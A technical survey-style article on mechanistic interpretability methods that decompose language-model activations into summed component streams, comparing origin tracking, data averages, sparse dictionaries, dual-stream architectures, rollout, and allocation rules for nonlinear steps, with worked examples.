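# Decomposing neural network activations into sums of component streams

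## Activations, layers and sums: the background

Decomposing activations into component streams is a way of analysing neural networks, mostly language models. At any point inside such a network, the effects of many inputs and internal parts are added together in one long vector of numbers. The method rewrites that vector as a sum of labelled vectors, for example one for each input word, and carries each of them through the following layers so that they still add up to the full vector. At the last layer, researchers can then state how much each word contributed to a prediction. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a model through its internal computations, whereas behavioural study looks only at inputs and outputs.

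### Vectors, layers and neurons

A neural network computes in layers. A typical layer takes a vector, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned constant vector (the bias), and passes each resulting number through a fixed nonlinear function. The ReLU, the simplest such function in common use, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The vector a layer produces for a particular input is the layer's activation, or hidden state. A neuron is a single position in the vector that comes out of the nonlinear function, so a layer with 4,000 neurons produces 4,000 numbers at that point.

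Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and hold one activation per token at every layer. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) lists GPT-2 Medium as having 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per activation, and Pythia-2.8B as having 32 layers and 2,560 numbers. After the last layer, the model gives every candidate next token a score called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total to produce probabilities. Attribution methods often explain the logit rather than the probability, because the logit is very nearly a linear function of the last activation.

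### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks, typically from 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). The model first looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. This vector is the token's embedding. Each block in turn adds its output to this vector, and the running total is called the residual stream.

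An attention head moves information between tokens. For the token at position $i$ it computes a query vector from $x_i$, and for each position $j$ up to and including $i$ a key vector from $x_j$. The dot product of query and key, divided by a constant, gives a score, and a softmax over all the scores gives weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head also computes a value vector $W_V x_j$ at each position. Its output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by an output matrix:

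$$a_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

The weights determine which positions the head draws on, and the values determine what it takes from them. The original transformer used 512 numbers per token and had eight heads per layer, each with queries, keys and values 64 numbers long. Textbooks usually present the heads as one operation that joins their results end to end and multiplies them by one matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, split that matrix into one piece per head and showed that the standard formula equals a sum of separate head outputs.

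The MLP block, also called the feedforward layer, processes each token separately. One matrix expands the token's vector (to 2,048 numbers in the original transformer), a nonlinear function turns each number into a neuron's activation, and a second matrix brings the result back to the original length. Each neuron has a fixed output vector in the second matrix, so the block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

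Most models normalise the input to attention and to the MLP. Layer norm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which needs less computation, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square. Barez and colleagues list newer variants of the other parts, such as the gated MLP blocks of Llama 3 and the mixture-of-experts layers of DeepSeek-V3. These change how a block computes its output, but the block still adds that output to the residual stream.

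### Component streams and linear steps

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, give a definition that fits many of the other methods too. Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the activation of token $i$ at layer $\ell$. A decomposition into $M$ parts is a set of vectors with

$$h_i^{\ell} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} h_{i,m}^{\ell}$$

at every token and every layer, where the label $m$ keeps its meaning throughout. The vectors under one label, followed from layer to layer, form a component stream. Adding the streams back together is recomposition, and it is exact when the result equals the original activation.

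Suppose the labels are the input tokens. At the embedding layer, token 3's vector goes entirely under label 3, and the other labels at that position hold zero. The first attention layer then adds contributions from positions 1 and 2 to position 3, and these go under labels 1 and 2. Biases don't come from any token, so *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) writes the logits as a sum of one vector per input token and a separate term for the biases.

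The equation alone is a weak constraint. It holds at every layer even if the entire activation is put under label 1 and every other label gets zero. The labels get their meaning from the rule that carries them from one layer to the next, and linear steps have an obvious rule.

The two parts $a=(2,1)$ and $b=(-1,3)$ sum to $h=(1,4)$. If $W$ is the linear map that sends $(x,y)$ to $(x+y,\;x-y)$, then $Wa=(3,1)$ and $Wb=(2,-4)$, which sum to $(5,-3)$. Applying $W$ directly to $h$ gives the same result. This works for any matrix and any number of parts, because every linear map satisfies $W(a+b)=Wa+Wb$. Applying the matrix to each part separately therefore gives a decomposition of the output, with no need to choose how to divide the output among the parts.

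### Where the sum breaks

If a ReLU follows $W$, the whole vector $(5,-3)$ becomes $(5,0)$. The parts, sent through separately, become $(3,1)$ and $(2,0)$, which add up to $(5,1)$. The results differ in the second neuron because part $a$ alone would have activated it, but part $b$ pulled its input well below zero, so it stayed off in the actual network. Arithmetic doesn't determine whether to divide that zero between the parts as 0 and 0, as 1 and −1, or in some other way, so each method needs a convention, called an allocation rule.

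Another difficulty with attention scores is that the query and key are both sums, so their product has cross terms. For example, $(q_a+q_b)\cdot(k_a+k_b)$ expands into four products, two of which belong to both labels at once. With $M$ labels there are $M^2$ products, so in a 1,000-token prompt with one label per token, up to a million terms can contribute to a single score. Gated MLP blocks have much the same problem because they also multiply two functions of the same input. The attention softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides by a total over all positions, so a higher weight on one token means lower weights elsewhere.

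Normalisation is the mild case because only its division is nonlinear. Subtracting the mean is linear, as Elhage and colleagues point out, and the learned scale and shift are a matrix and a bias. RMSNorm divides the vector $h=(1,4)$ by its root mean square, about 2.92. The parts $a$ and $b$ still add up to the normalised $h$ if both are divided by 2.92, but not if each is divided by its own root mean square (1.58 and 2.24). Hong and colleagues therefore compute the divisor from the whole vector and apply it to every part. The streams are still never quite separate, because a very large one raises the divisor and shrinks all the others.

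Researchers usually avoid most of these obstacles by freezing parts of the computation. They run the network once on the input of interest, record the attention weights and normalisation divisors, and then treat these as constants. This reduces attention to a weighted sum of values, with no query-key products or softmax to decompose. Elhage and colleagues describe this as running the model twice, using the attention weights from the first run in the second. In a model made only of attention layers, freezing makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens.

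They could not do the same for MLP blocks, because the activation function (GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU) is nonlinear. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022), which studies the language model BERT, similarly finds that only the MLP term prevents a complete linear split. A linear map fitted to that term left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, so replacing the MLPs with their best linear approximation would lose much of what they do, at least in BERT.

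### The residual stream is already a sum

One decomposition needs none of this machinery. Since every block adds its output to the vector that came in, the last activation of a model with $L$ layers is

$$h^{L} = h^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{attn}^{\ell} + \mathrm{mlp}^{\ell}\right)$$

where $h^0$ is the embedding and the other terms are what the attention and MLP blocks actually produced. In GPT-2 Medium that makes 49 vectors per token: the embedding, 24 attention outputs and 24 MLP outputs. The split is always available, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) notes, and it involves no approximation.

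Once the normalisation is frozen, the logits are the last activation multiplied by one matrix, the unembedding. Multiplying each block's output by that matrix separately therefore shows which next tokens' logits it raises. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) names this property as the basis for attribution. *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* (2024) applied the idea to Llama-2-7B on AGNews, a task of sorting news stories by topic. Two slightly different prompt templates gave accuracies of 0.39 and 0.89. The accuracies of the individual heads and MLP blocks were nevertheless highly correlated between the templates. The best of them exceeded 0.7 even where the full model did badly, so some correct predictions were outweighed in the sum.

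The block sum doesn't show which earlier tokens contributed to a block's output. Suppose a head in layer 10 puts a weight of 0.75 on position 5 and 0.25 on position 6, and that the values there, after the output matrix, are $(4,0)$ and $(0,8)$. The head's output is $(3,2)$, which the block sum includes in the layer 10 term. We can use the attention weights to work out that $(3,0)$ came from position 5 and $(0,2)$ from position 6. But by layer 10, nine layers of attention and MLPs have made the vector at position 5 a mixture of tokens 1 to 5, so the original token at that position may account for little of it.

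One also cannot recover the individual components by inspecting their sum. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have already written into the stream. The individual coordinates don't help either, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would produce a model with identical behaviour.

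*Why bother with geometry?* (2023) uses both kinds of label to split the activations of encoder-decoder transformers built for translation. It splits them first by the sublayer that produced each term and then by origin: the source sentence, the target-side words, or the model's own biases. The split by sublayer only requires reading off what each sublayer added, while the split by origin requires passing all three parts through every sublayer in turn, from the bottom of the network up. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* uses a coarser split by origin that takes less computation. It subtracts the token's own embedding from the activation and calls the remainder "context". The two parts sum to the activation by construction, but "context" combines the contributions of every other token and every earlier block.

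The terms of the block sum also depend on one another. Layer 10 computes its output from what layers 1 to 9 wrote, so a change in layer 3 alters its own term and many later ones. *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* separates a component's direct contribution to the output from its indirect contributions through later components, and measures only the direct one. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons may clear out what earlier layers wrote by writing its negative, which appears in the sum as two large vectors that cancel.

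### Removing parts, and three questions

Ablation means removing a component, or replacing it with zero or an average, and running the network again. The resulting change in the output is the component's causal effect.

A deletion test removes inputs or parts in order of their scores and measures how fast the prediction changes. For example, Hong and colleagues mask the highest-scoring K% of the tokens in a prompt and record the relative change in the probability of the correct answer.

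To check whether the parts of a decomposition add up to the original activation, one can sum them and compare the result with that activation.

A split can add up to the correct total even if the individual shares are wrong, as it does when everything is assigned to label 1. Every nonlinear step allows many splits with the same total, and each layer's split starts from the shares at the previous layer, so errors in the shares can grow with depth.

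A part's share does not necessarily predict the effect of removing that part. The share describes a single run, often with parts of the computation frozen, while removal lets attention weights and neurons change. In the small example above, the second neuron was off, and a reasonable allocation rule would give both parts a share of zero in it, yet removing $b$ raises the neuron from 0 to 1.

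## How a labelled sum differs from an unlabelled mixture

A vector does not determine its parts. For any activation $h$ and any vector $a$ of the same length, $h = a + (h - a)$, so every vector is a possible part of $h$. With more parts, more of them can be chosen freely. The block sum of GPT-2 Medium has 49 terms, and one could replace 48 of them with arbitrary lists of 1,024 numbers and choose the last to make the total exactly $h$, even though the parts would then have nothing to do with the network.

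The labels carry information that the activation lacks. Researchers have taken this information from a record of how the network computed the vector, from averages over many texts, from a dictionary of directions fitted to many activations, or from an architecture that keeps the parts separate from the start. Each source gives a different sum for the same activation.

### Signals that cancel

Suppose one part of an activation is $(5, 0)$ and another is $(-5, 1)$, so they sum to $(0, 1)$. The first coordinate of the sum is 0 because two large values cancel, but the sum alone does not show this. If a change to the prompt removes only the second part, that coordinate jumps from 0 to 5, and a later neuron that responds to it may switch on.

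The vector $(0, 1)$ is the sum of $(5, 0)$ and $(-5, 1)$, but it is also the sum of $(500, 0)$ and $(-500, 1)$, and anyone can write down such pairs without looking at a network. A cancellation is a finding only if components of the network produced both vectors, for example if an attention head wrote $(5, 0)$ and a later MLP block wrote $(-5, 1)$.

### Tracking where each vector came from

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) labels the parts by input token, the same split by origin that the background section followed through one attention layer. These labels depend on the run that produced the vector and can't be determined from the vector alone. Two prompts could produce exactly the same activation at some position but different origin sums, because their tokens contributed differently along the way. Later layers would still process the two vectors identically if the other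 positions also matched. An origin label describes how an activation was produced, and anything it implies about later layers has to be worked out from those layers' weights.

An origin label also doesn't describe a vector's content. By layer 10, the vector labelled "token 3" has passed through nine layers of weights and may have little in common with the embedding it started from.

### Averages over data

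A sum can also come from statistics, with no record of the computation. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, run a model on $C$ texts of $T$ tokens each and collect the activation $h_{c,t}$ for every text $c$ and position $t$ at a given layer. They then write

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

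with

$$\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} h_{c,t}, \qquad \mathrm{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \mathrm{ctx}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_{c,t} - \mu$$

The last term, $\mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$, is whatever remains, so the sum is exact by construction. The decomposition has the form of a two-way analysis of variance, with text and position as factors.

This example of the decomposition uses one coordinate, two texts and two positions. The activations are 2 and 4 in the first text and 6 and 12 in the second. The overall mean is 6. The position means are 4 and 8, so the position terms are −2 and 2. The text means are 3 and 9, so the context terms are −3 and 3. The second text's activation at position 2 is $12 = 6 + 2 + 3 + 1$, where the final 1 is the residual.

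In trained models, the terms have a good deal of structure. Song and Zhong applied the split to GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2 and found that the position vectors formed a smooth curve, often a spiral, in a subspace of roughly 9 to 13 dimensions, while the context vectors clustered by topic. Position and context vectors were nearly perpendicular in GPT-2, with an average cosine of 0.05 or less, but the average was 0.32 in Llama 2 on WikiText. The relative size of the position term, measured as the ratio of its largest singular value to that of the mean-centred activations, varied even more, from 0.84 in GPT-2 to 0.07 in Llama 2.

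The split also gives a plausible reason why so many heads attend to nearby tokens. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the positional part of the query-key score by itself was highest at the token's own position for over 80% of positions. Because the position curve is smooth, neighbouring tokens also score highly.

Song and Zhong compute each term separately from each layer's activations, and no rule connects "pos" at layer 5 to "pos" at layer 6. A nonlinear step can also shift part of the activation from one term to another. For example, suppose two texts have activations of −1 and 1 at the same position. The mean is 0, so the context terms account for everything. After a ReLU, the activations are 0 and 1, and the mean is 0.5, which came entirely from what had been context terms.

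The same geometry appears at every layer of GPT-2, but Song and Zhong reject the explanation that the residual stream simply passes it along. They note that the average length of the activations grows more than a hundredfold through the network and that the activations at layers 0 and 1 are nearly perpendicular.

The terms also depend on activations that had no influence on the one being split. Adding a text to the sample changes $\mu$, which changes the decomposition of every other text's activations. Because $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ averages over the whole text, the context term at position 3 includes the effects of later tokens, even in a model that processes text left to right. The labels "position" and "context" refer to averages and do not identify the source of each term.

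### Learned dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that maps an activation to a long list of coefficients, mostly zeros, and then reconstructs the activation from them. *Methodological disaster zone* describes the reconstruction as a weighted sum of the decoder's columns, so each column is a candidate feature direction. A label here is a learned direction, which researchers name by looking at the inputs on which its coefficient is large. The reconstruction usually leaves a remainder.

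Dictionaries normally contain more directions than the activation has dimensions, because of the hypothesis, called superposition, that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys this hypothesis. With that many directions, a vector can be written exactly as many different sums, even when the dictionary is fixed. If the dictionary contains $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, the vector $(1,1)$ is either the third direction alone or the sum of the other two. The training objective penalises nonzero coefficients, so it favours the single direction.

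The dictionary itself isn't unique either. Shi and colleagues present a construction by Chanin and colleagues in which one feature, with direction $w_1$, can occur alone, while another, with direction $w_2$, occurs only together with it. The directions are perpendicular and of length 1. The dictionary consists of $D_1 = w_1$ and $D_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1$, where $\delta$ is any number from 0 to 1. When both features are present, the coefficients are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

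$$(1-\delta)\,w_1 + (w_2 + \delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2$$

This is correct for every $\delta$, so infinitely many dictionaries give perfect recomposition. The sum of the coefficients falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises, so the sparsity penalty pushes towards $\delta = 1$. When $\delta = 1$, the first coefficient is zero whenever the second feature is present, even though the first is present too.

Something similar happens in a trained model. In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, one component was active on words beginning with S but not on "short", where a component specific to that word was active instead. Setting the "short" component to zero reduced the correct letter's lead over the other letters by more than 6 logits, while no other component had an effect above 0.5 logits. Anyone relying on the labels would have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent the word's first letter.

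In practice, the parts vary more when the dictionary's size changes than when only its random start does. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 directions from different random starts, and that 94% of the directions in the first had a close match in the second (a cosine of at least 0.7). A further dictionary of 2,304 directions was fitted to the 49,152 directions of a larger GPT-2 dictionary. It explained 55% of their variance with about four components each, so many of the larger dictionary's parts were themselves sums.

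Like the averages, a dictionary fitted to one layer has no connection to the dictionary at the next. Transcoders add a connection by learning to reproduce a block's output from its input.

### Labels built into the architecture

All of these sums start from a network whose designers made no provision for them. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, instead divide the residual stream before training:

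$$x = x_t + x_e$$

The token stream $x_t$ starts as the token embeddings, and only attention adds to it. The context stream $x_e$ starts at zero, and only the MLP blocks add to it. Queries, keys and the MLPs take the sum $x = x_t + x_e$ as input, but the attention values are computed from $x_t$ alone. In a frozen-token variant, $x_t$ keeps the original embeddings throughout, and both attention and the MLPs add to $x_e$.

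Kerce and Fox trained small models, of under 30 million parameters, on grade-school teaching materials. After one epoch the validation loss was 2.58 with a single stream, 2.67 with two and 2.66 with the frozen-token variant, an increase of a little over 3%. (The 2.5% and 8% in the paper's abstract are the costs of a different restriction, on how attention heads exchange information.)

The equations show that the two-stream model differs from the single-stream baseline only in its attention values, which cannot carry MLP outputs from one position to another. Keeping two running totals would change nothing if every later step read their sum, and the block outputs of any ordinary transformer can be grouped in the same way. In return for this increase, the restriction on attention values makes the token stream easier to decompose. With the attention weights and normalisation divisors frozen,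 the stream is a linear function of the embeddings, apart from biases, and splits exactly by input token at every layer with no allocation rule for the MLPs.

Information still passes between the two streams, even though attention and the MLP write to different ones. The MLP takes in $x_t + x_e$, so what it adds to the context stream depends on the tokens. The queries and keys also use the sum, so earlier MLP outputs affect the weights with which attention copies tokens into the token stream. If $x_t = (5, 0)$ and $x_e = (-5, 1)$, the MLP receives $(0, 1)$. It receives the same input if $x_t = (0, 0)$ and $x_e = (0, 1)$, so its output is the same in both cases even though the streams store different values.

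Removing the token stream from a trained model raised the loss from 2.85 to 3.89, and removing the context stream raised it to 3.12. The model therefore relies more on the token stream, which is unsurprising because that stream contains the embeddings. Replacing the token stream with random vocabulary embeddings gave a loss of 3.65, which is lower than the loss from removing it, although the paper describes replacement as worse.

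Some evidence suggests that a frozen token stream makes parts easier to manipulate separately. In *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, Kerce and Fox (2026) trained models of this type on simple stories, then damped the heads whose attention depended most on word position. They measured whether the models still attended to the sensible noun in sentences such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it". Damping impaired this by 0.16 standard deviations, against 0.67 in a standard transformer. The model also isolated its attention heads from one another, so the frozen stream may not explain the difference. Its loss was higher than the standard transformer's (1.91 against 1.81), but it was also smaller (18.5 million parameters against 22.2 million).

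An architecture can label individual units instead of streams. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) replaces MLP neurons with pairs of detectors $A$ and $B$, each limited to values between 0 and 1, and combines them as "A and B" or "A and not B". This design constrains what a unit detects but not the vector it writes. By Oskin's measure, 78% of these detectors responded decisively and varied with context, but only about half wrote something that corresponded to a category of words. A clear label for what triggers a unit therefore doesn't guarantee one for the vector it adds to the sum.

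### Rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI

Before researchers carried whole vectors through a network, they tracked origin with single numbers. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, represents each layer by a table of mixing weights. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the fraction of position $i$'s new content that comes from position $j$. Multiplying the tables of all layers,

$$R = A^{(L)} \cdots A^{(2)} A^{(1)}$$

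gives an estimate of how much each input token contributes to each final position.

The original version took these fractions from attention weights, which leave out the size of the values that the weights multiply. GlobEnc and ALTI, both from 2022, still multiply the tables together but calculate the fractions differently. As Modarressi and colleagues describe them, GlobEnc splits the output of each layer's attention block into one vector per input position, including the effects of residual connections and layer norms, and weights each position by the length of its vector. ALTI replaces length, which its developers found unreliable, with the distance between each vector and the attention block's full output. Both gave better results than raw attention weights. Neither includes the nonlinear MLP computation or the final classification layer.

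Reducing a vector to one number loses its direction and sign. Suppose positions 2 and 3 each draw half their content from token 1, through different heads, and position 4 draws equally on positions 2 and 3 in the next layer. Rollout gives token 1 a share of $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ in position 4. But if token 1 contributed $(5, 0)$ to position 2 and $(-5, 0)$ to position 3, and the next layer averages these vectors, its actual contribution to position 4 is zero.

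Direction matters even without cancellation. If the next layer's value matrix zeroes out the second coordinate, it removes a contribution of $(0, 8)$ but not one of $(3, 0)$. A table based on lengths still ranks the first above the second, and that ranking carries into every later layer. Because the weights are never negative, rollout also cannot show whether a token supports a prediction or counts against it.

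When each row of each table sums to one, so does each row of the product, so rollout's shares total 100% at any depth. In the example above, however, half of that total would go to a token that contributed nothing. Modarressi, also the first author of GlobEnc, and colleagues concluded that multiplying the tables was the most important weakness, and in DecompX they propagated the vectors instead.

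### Structure that the network may not use

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a forum post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, raises a more basic objection to sums derived from the activations alone. It argues that such methods are likely to find "features of the activations" rather than "features of the model". The activations contain patterns from the data, and a network with limited capacity cannot use all of them.

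One example in the post is a layer of ten ReLU neurons that approximates $x^2$. The output depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of neuron activations, which the output weights determine. Principal component analysis (a method that finds the directions of greatest variation) or a sparse autoencoder would return several directions, probably not including the one that affects the output. In another example, a model represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse dictionary would still tend to learn four components, one for each combination such as "red square", because then only one is active at a time.

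Shi and colleagues also collect evidence that a direction with a convincing name may have no role in the computation. Hänni and colleagues proved that in suitable random one-layer networks, with no training, a linear map can read out every "A and B" combination of the inputs. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction in BERT. The readers found a pattern for 80% of BERT's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences.

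Commenters on the post accepted its examples more readily than its title. Some proposed intervening on a feature and checking whether the output changes as expected, which would at least expose structure that the network ignores. Another objected that nobody knows what the ideal output would be after such an intervention, and that a direction close to a true feature would also pass the test. Others argued that it is valuable to know that a model represents "red" and "square" even if it combines them differently inside. The authors replied that the same argument could be made for individual neurons, which represent the activations perfectly but explain very little.

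Another reply was that one can repair a decomposition afterwards by taking its effect on the output into account. One commenter pointed out that in the $x^2$ example, the gradient of the output with respect to the activations is a multiple of the right direction. The authors regarded this as agreement with their claim, since the gradient brings in information about the network's later computation. They had also said that the argument was not conclusive. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, goes further, arguing that the features a model uses need not form a basis or dictionary for its activations, in which case no way of splitting the activation vector would recover them.

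The objection applies most strongly to averages and single-layer dictionaries. A split by origin uses the network's own weights to carry each part forward, so it does not lead us to mistake a pattern in the data for a step in the computation. It can still overstate a part's importance, because a long vector may lie in directions that no later layer reads, like the nine idle directions in the $x^2$ example. To judge a component stream's importance, we therefore need to multiply it by the weights that follow and not rely on its length alone.

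## Dividing the output of a nonlinear step among its inputs

Multiplying a component stream by the weights that follow works only until the next nonlinear step, which turns several streams into one number. An allocation rule then has to divide that number among the streams.

If a ReLU neuron receives 3 from stream $a$ and −2 from stream $b$, its total input is 1, so it outputs 1. Researchers have used at least five rules to divide this output between the streams, and no two of them agree. The neuron writes its activation times a fixed vector $v$ to the residual stream, so the rules also disagree about how much of that vector comes from each stream. A rule that assigns 3 to $a$ attributes $3v$ to it, about three times as much as a rule that assigns it 0.993.

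### The ratio rule

The ratio rule multiplies every part by the same number, the neuron's output divided by its total input. If the parts are $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and their sum is $x$, the share of part $m$ is

$$s_m = \frac{f(x)}{x}\, x_m$$

In the example the ratio is 1/1, so $a$ gets 3 and $b$ gets −2. The shares add up to $f(x)$ because the parts add up to $x$. Modarressi and colleagues use this rule in DecompX. In effect, they replace the activation function with a straight line through the origin and the point $(x, f(x))$.

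For a ReLU, the ratio is 1 when the neuron is active, which leaves every part unchanged, and 0 when it is inactive, which removes every part. For GELU, the ratio is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than the input. For SiLU, a similar function common in gated MLPs, it is the sigmoid of the input. All three ratios lie between 0 and 1, so no part grows as it passes through the neuron.

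The rule needs a function that is zero at zero. The sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, outputs 0.5 for an input of 0. If it receives 3 and −2.99, its total input is 0.01, its output is about 0.5025, and the ratio of output to input is about 50.25. The shares are then about 150.75 and −150.25. They still add up to the output, but they are this large because the rule divides by a number close to zero. If the parts cancel exactly, no ratio works, because the output is 0.5 and every multiple of zero is zero.

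Modarressi and colleagues also assume that the function never decreases. GELU breaks this assumption slightly for negative inputs, but they ignore the violation because the values there are small. The ratio is undefined when the input is exactly zero, even for GELU and SiLU. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the output of both functions is also zero there, so one can set every share to zero.

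Layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that work backward from the prediction, makes the same division. It passes a neuron's whole score from its output to its input, then divides the score among the parts in proportion to their size. Arras and colleagues also describe a variant that counts only the positive parts. In the example, $a$ is the only positive part, so it gets the whole output and the shares are 1 and 0. Arras and colleagues report that the proportional rule has worked well for language, while rules like the positive-only variant have worked better for image networks.

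### Softmax sharing

Hong and colleagues divide a neuron's output with a softmax over the parts:

$$s_m = \frac{e^{x_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{x_{m'}}}\, f(x)$$

Since $e^3$ is about 20.09 and $e^{-2}$ about 0.135, $a$ gets 0.993 and $b$ gets 0.007. Stream $b$ gets a positive share even though it lowered the neuron's input, because every part gets a positive share when the neuron's output is positive.

Suppose a third stream contributes zero to the neuron. Its exponential is 1, so it receives $1/(20.09+0.135+1)$, or about 4.7% of the output. In a 100-token prompt with one label per token, the activation at position 2 can contain contributions only from tokens 1 and 2, so the other 98 streams are zero. If the first two contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron, the zero streams together receive 83% of its output, and $a$'s share falls to 17%. The published formula sums over all labels, so unless the implementation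 excludes the zero streams, later tokens are credited with output at earlier positions, which they cannot influence.

The division also depends on the scale of the inputs. Dividing both inputs by ten gives 0.3 and −0.2, and the softmax then splits the output 62% to 38% instead of 99% to 1%. The ratio rule would divide both shares by ten. Scale matters because the published formula computes the softmax from the streams before normalisation, whereas the neuron receives the normalised vector.

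Merging streams also changes their combined score. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", Hong and colleagues score the three pieces of the surname at 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36, which sum to 6.05. When they treat the surname as one stream from the start, it scores 4.12. The total for the whole prompt is the same either way, apart from rounding. Their method freezes everything except the division of neuron outputs, so the difference must come from softmax sharing.

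### Averaging over orders

Another approach is to add the parts one at a time and record how much each changes the output. If $a$ comes first, the output rises from 0 to 3, and $b$ then lowers it to 1, so $a$'s share is 3 and $b$'s is −2. If $b$ comes first, the output stays at 0, and $a$ then raises it to 1, so $a$'s share is 1 and $b$'s is 0.

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, average over all orders, which here gives 2 and −1. This is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For two parts it reads

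$$s_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,f(a) - f(0)\,\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,f(a+b) - f(b)\,\big]$$

"Beyond Word Importance" adds the inputs to a nonlinear step one at a time and averages each input's effect on the output over all possible orders. The method was developed for LSTMs, which read a text word by word and update their state through sigmoid and tanh functions. Earlier work had used a single fixed order, but the parts in this decomposition, such as the current word and the previous state, have no natural order.

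The differences add up to $f(x) - f(0)$. For ReLU and tanh this equals the output, but for a sigmoid it is 0.5 too small, and the missing 0.5 must be assigned to some term, such as the bias. Murdoch and colleagues found that their results improved when they put the bias first in every order. If the bias term then receives all of $f(\text{bias})$, the terms add up to the full output.

Averaging differs most from the ratio rule when a neuron is off. In the background section's example, the second neuron received 1 from $a$ and −4 from $b$, and its output was 0. The ratio rule assigns 0 to both streams, while averaging assigns 0.5 to $a$ and −0.5 to $b$, because $a$ would have activated the neuron and $b$ prevented it.

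The number of orders grows factorially with the number of parts. Murdoch and colleagues use at most four parts, which gives at most 24 orders, but ten parts give more than 3.6 million. A method with one stream per token would therefore need an approximation at every neuron.

### The "alone first" rule

Many analyses concern only one part, such as a particular phrase. One can then apply the function to that part alone and assign the rest of the output to everything else:

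$$s_a = f(a), \qquad s_{\text{rest}} = f(a+b) - f(a)$$

When $a$ is the part of interest, $a$ gets 3 and the rest gets −2. When $b$ is the part of interest, $b$ gets 0 and the rest gets 1. The two shares in each run add up to the neuron's output of 1, but the share of $a$ from the first run and the share of $b$ from the second add up to 3.

In *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) apply this rule to layer norm and softmax in a recurrent language model with one attention head. They chose it to keep information from the other inputs out of the part of interest. The rule does this at a single step, because $f(a)$ does not depend on $b$.

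Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, turn the failure of separate runs to add up into a measurement. They write $h_A$ for the part of an activation that contextual decomposition, the method of Murdoch and colleagues, assigns to a set of words $A$. They then compute

$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h_{A\cup B} - (h_A + h_B)\rVert}{\lVert h_{A\cup B}\rVert}$$

The value is zero if the two sets contribute independently. For the neuron under the "alone first" rule, it would be $|1-(3+0)|/1 = 2$. In an LSTM trained on English Wikipedia text, the measure was generally higher for pairs of words closer in the sentence's grammatical structure, even among pairs the same number of words apart. So the gap between separate runs seems to reflect how strongly the network combines the words.

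### Testing the rules

Another way to measure each part's effect is to remove it. Without $a$, the neuron's output falls from 1 to 0, so $a$ has an effect of 1. Without $b$, the output rises from 1 to 3, so $b$ has an effect of −2. These effects sum to −1, but the output is 1, so they cannot serve as shares of it.

| Rule | Share of $a$ | Share of $b$ | Sum | Share of an added stream with input 0 |
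|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive parts only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Softmax | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1 | 0.047 |
| Shapley average | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alone first, separate runs | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Removal effect | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

One might require a rule to have four properties: the shares add up to the output, a zero input gets nothing, equal inputs get equal shares, and an input that lowers an active neuron's total input gets a negative share.

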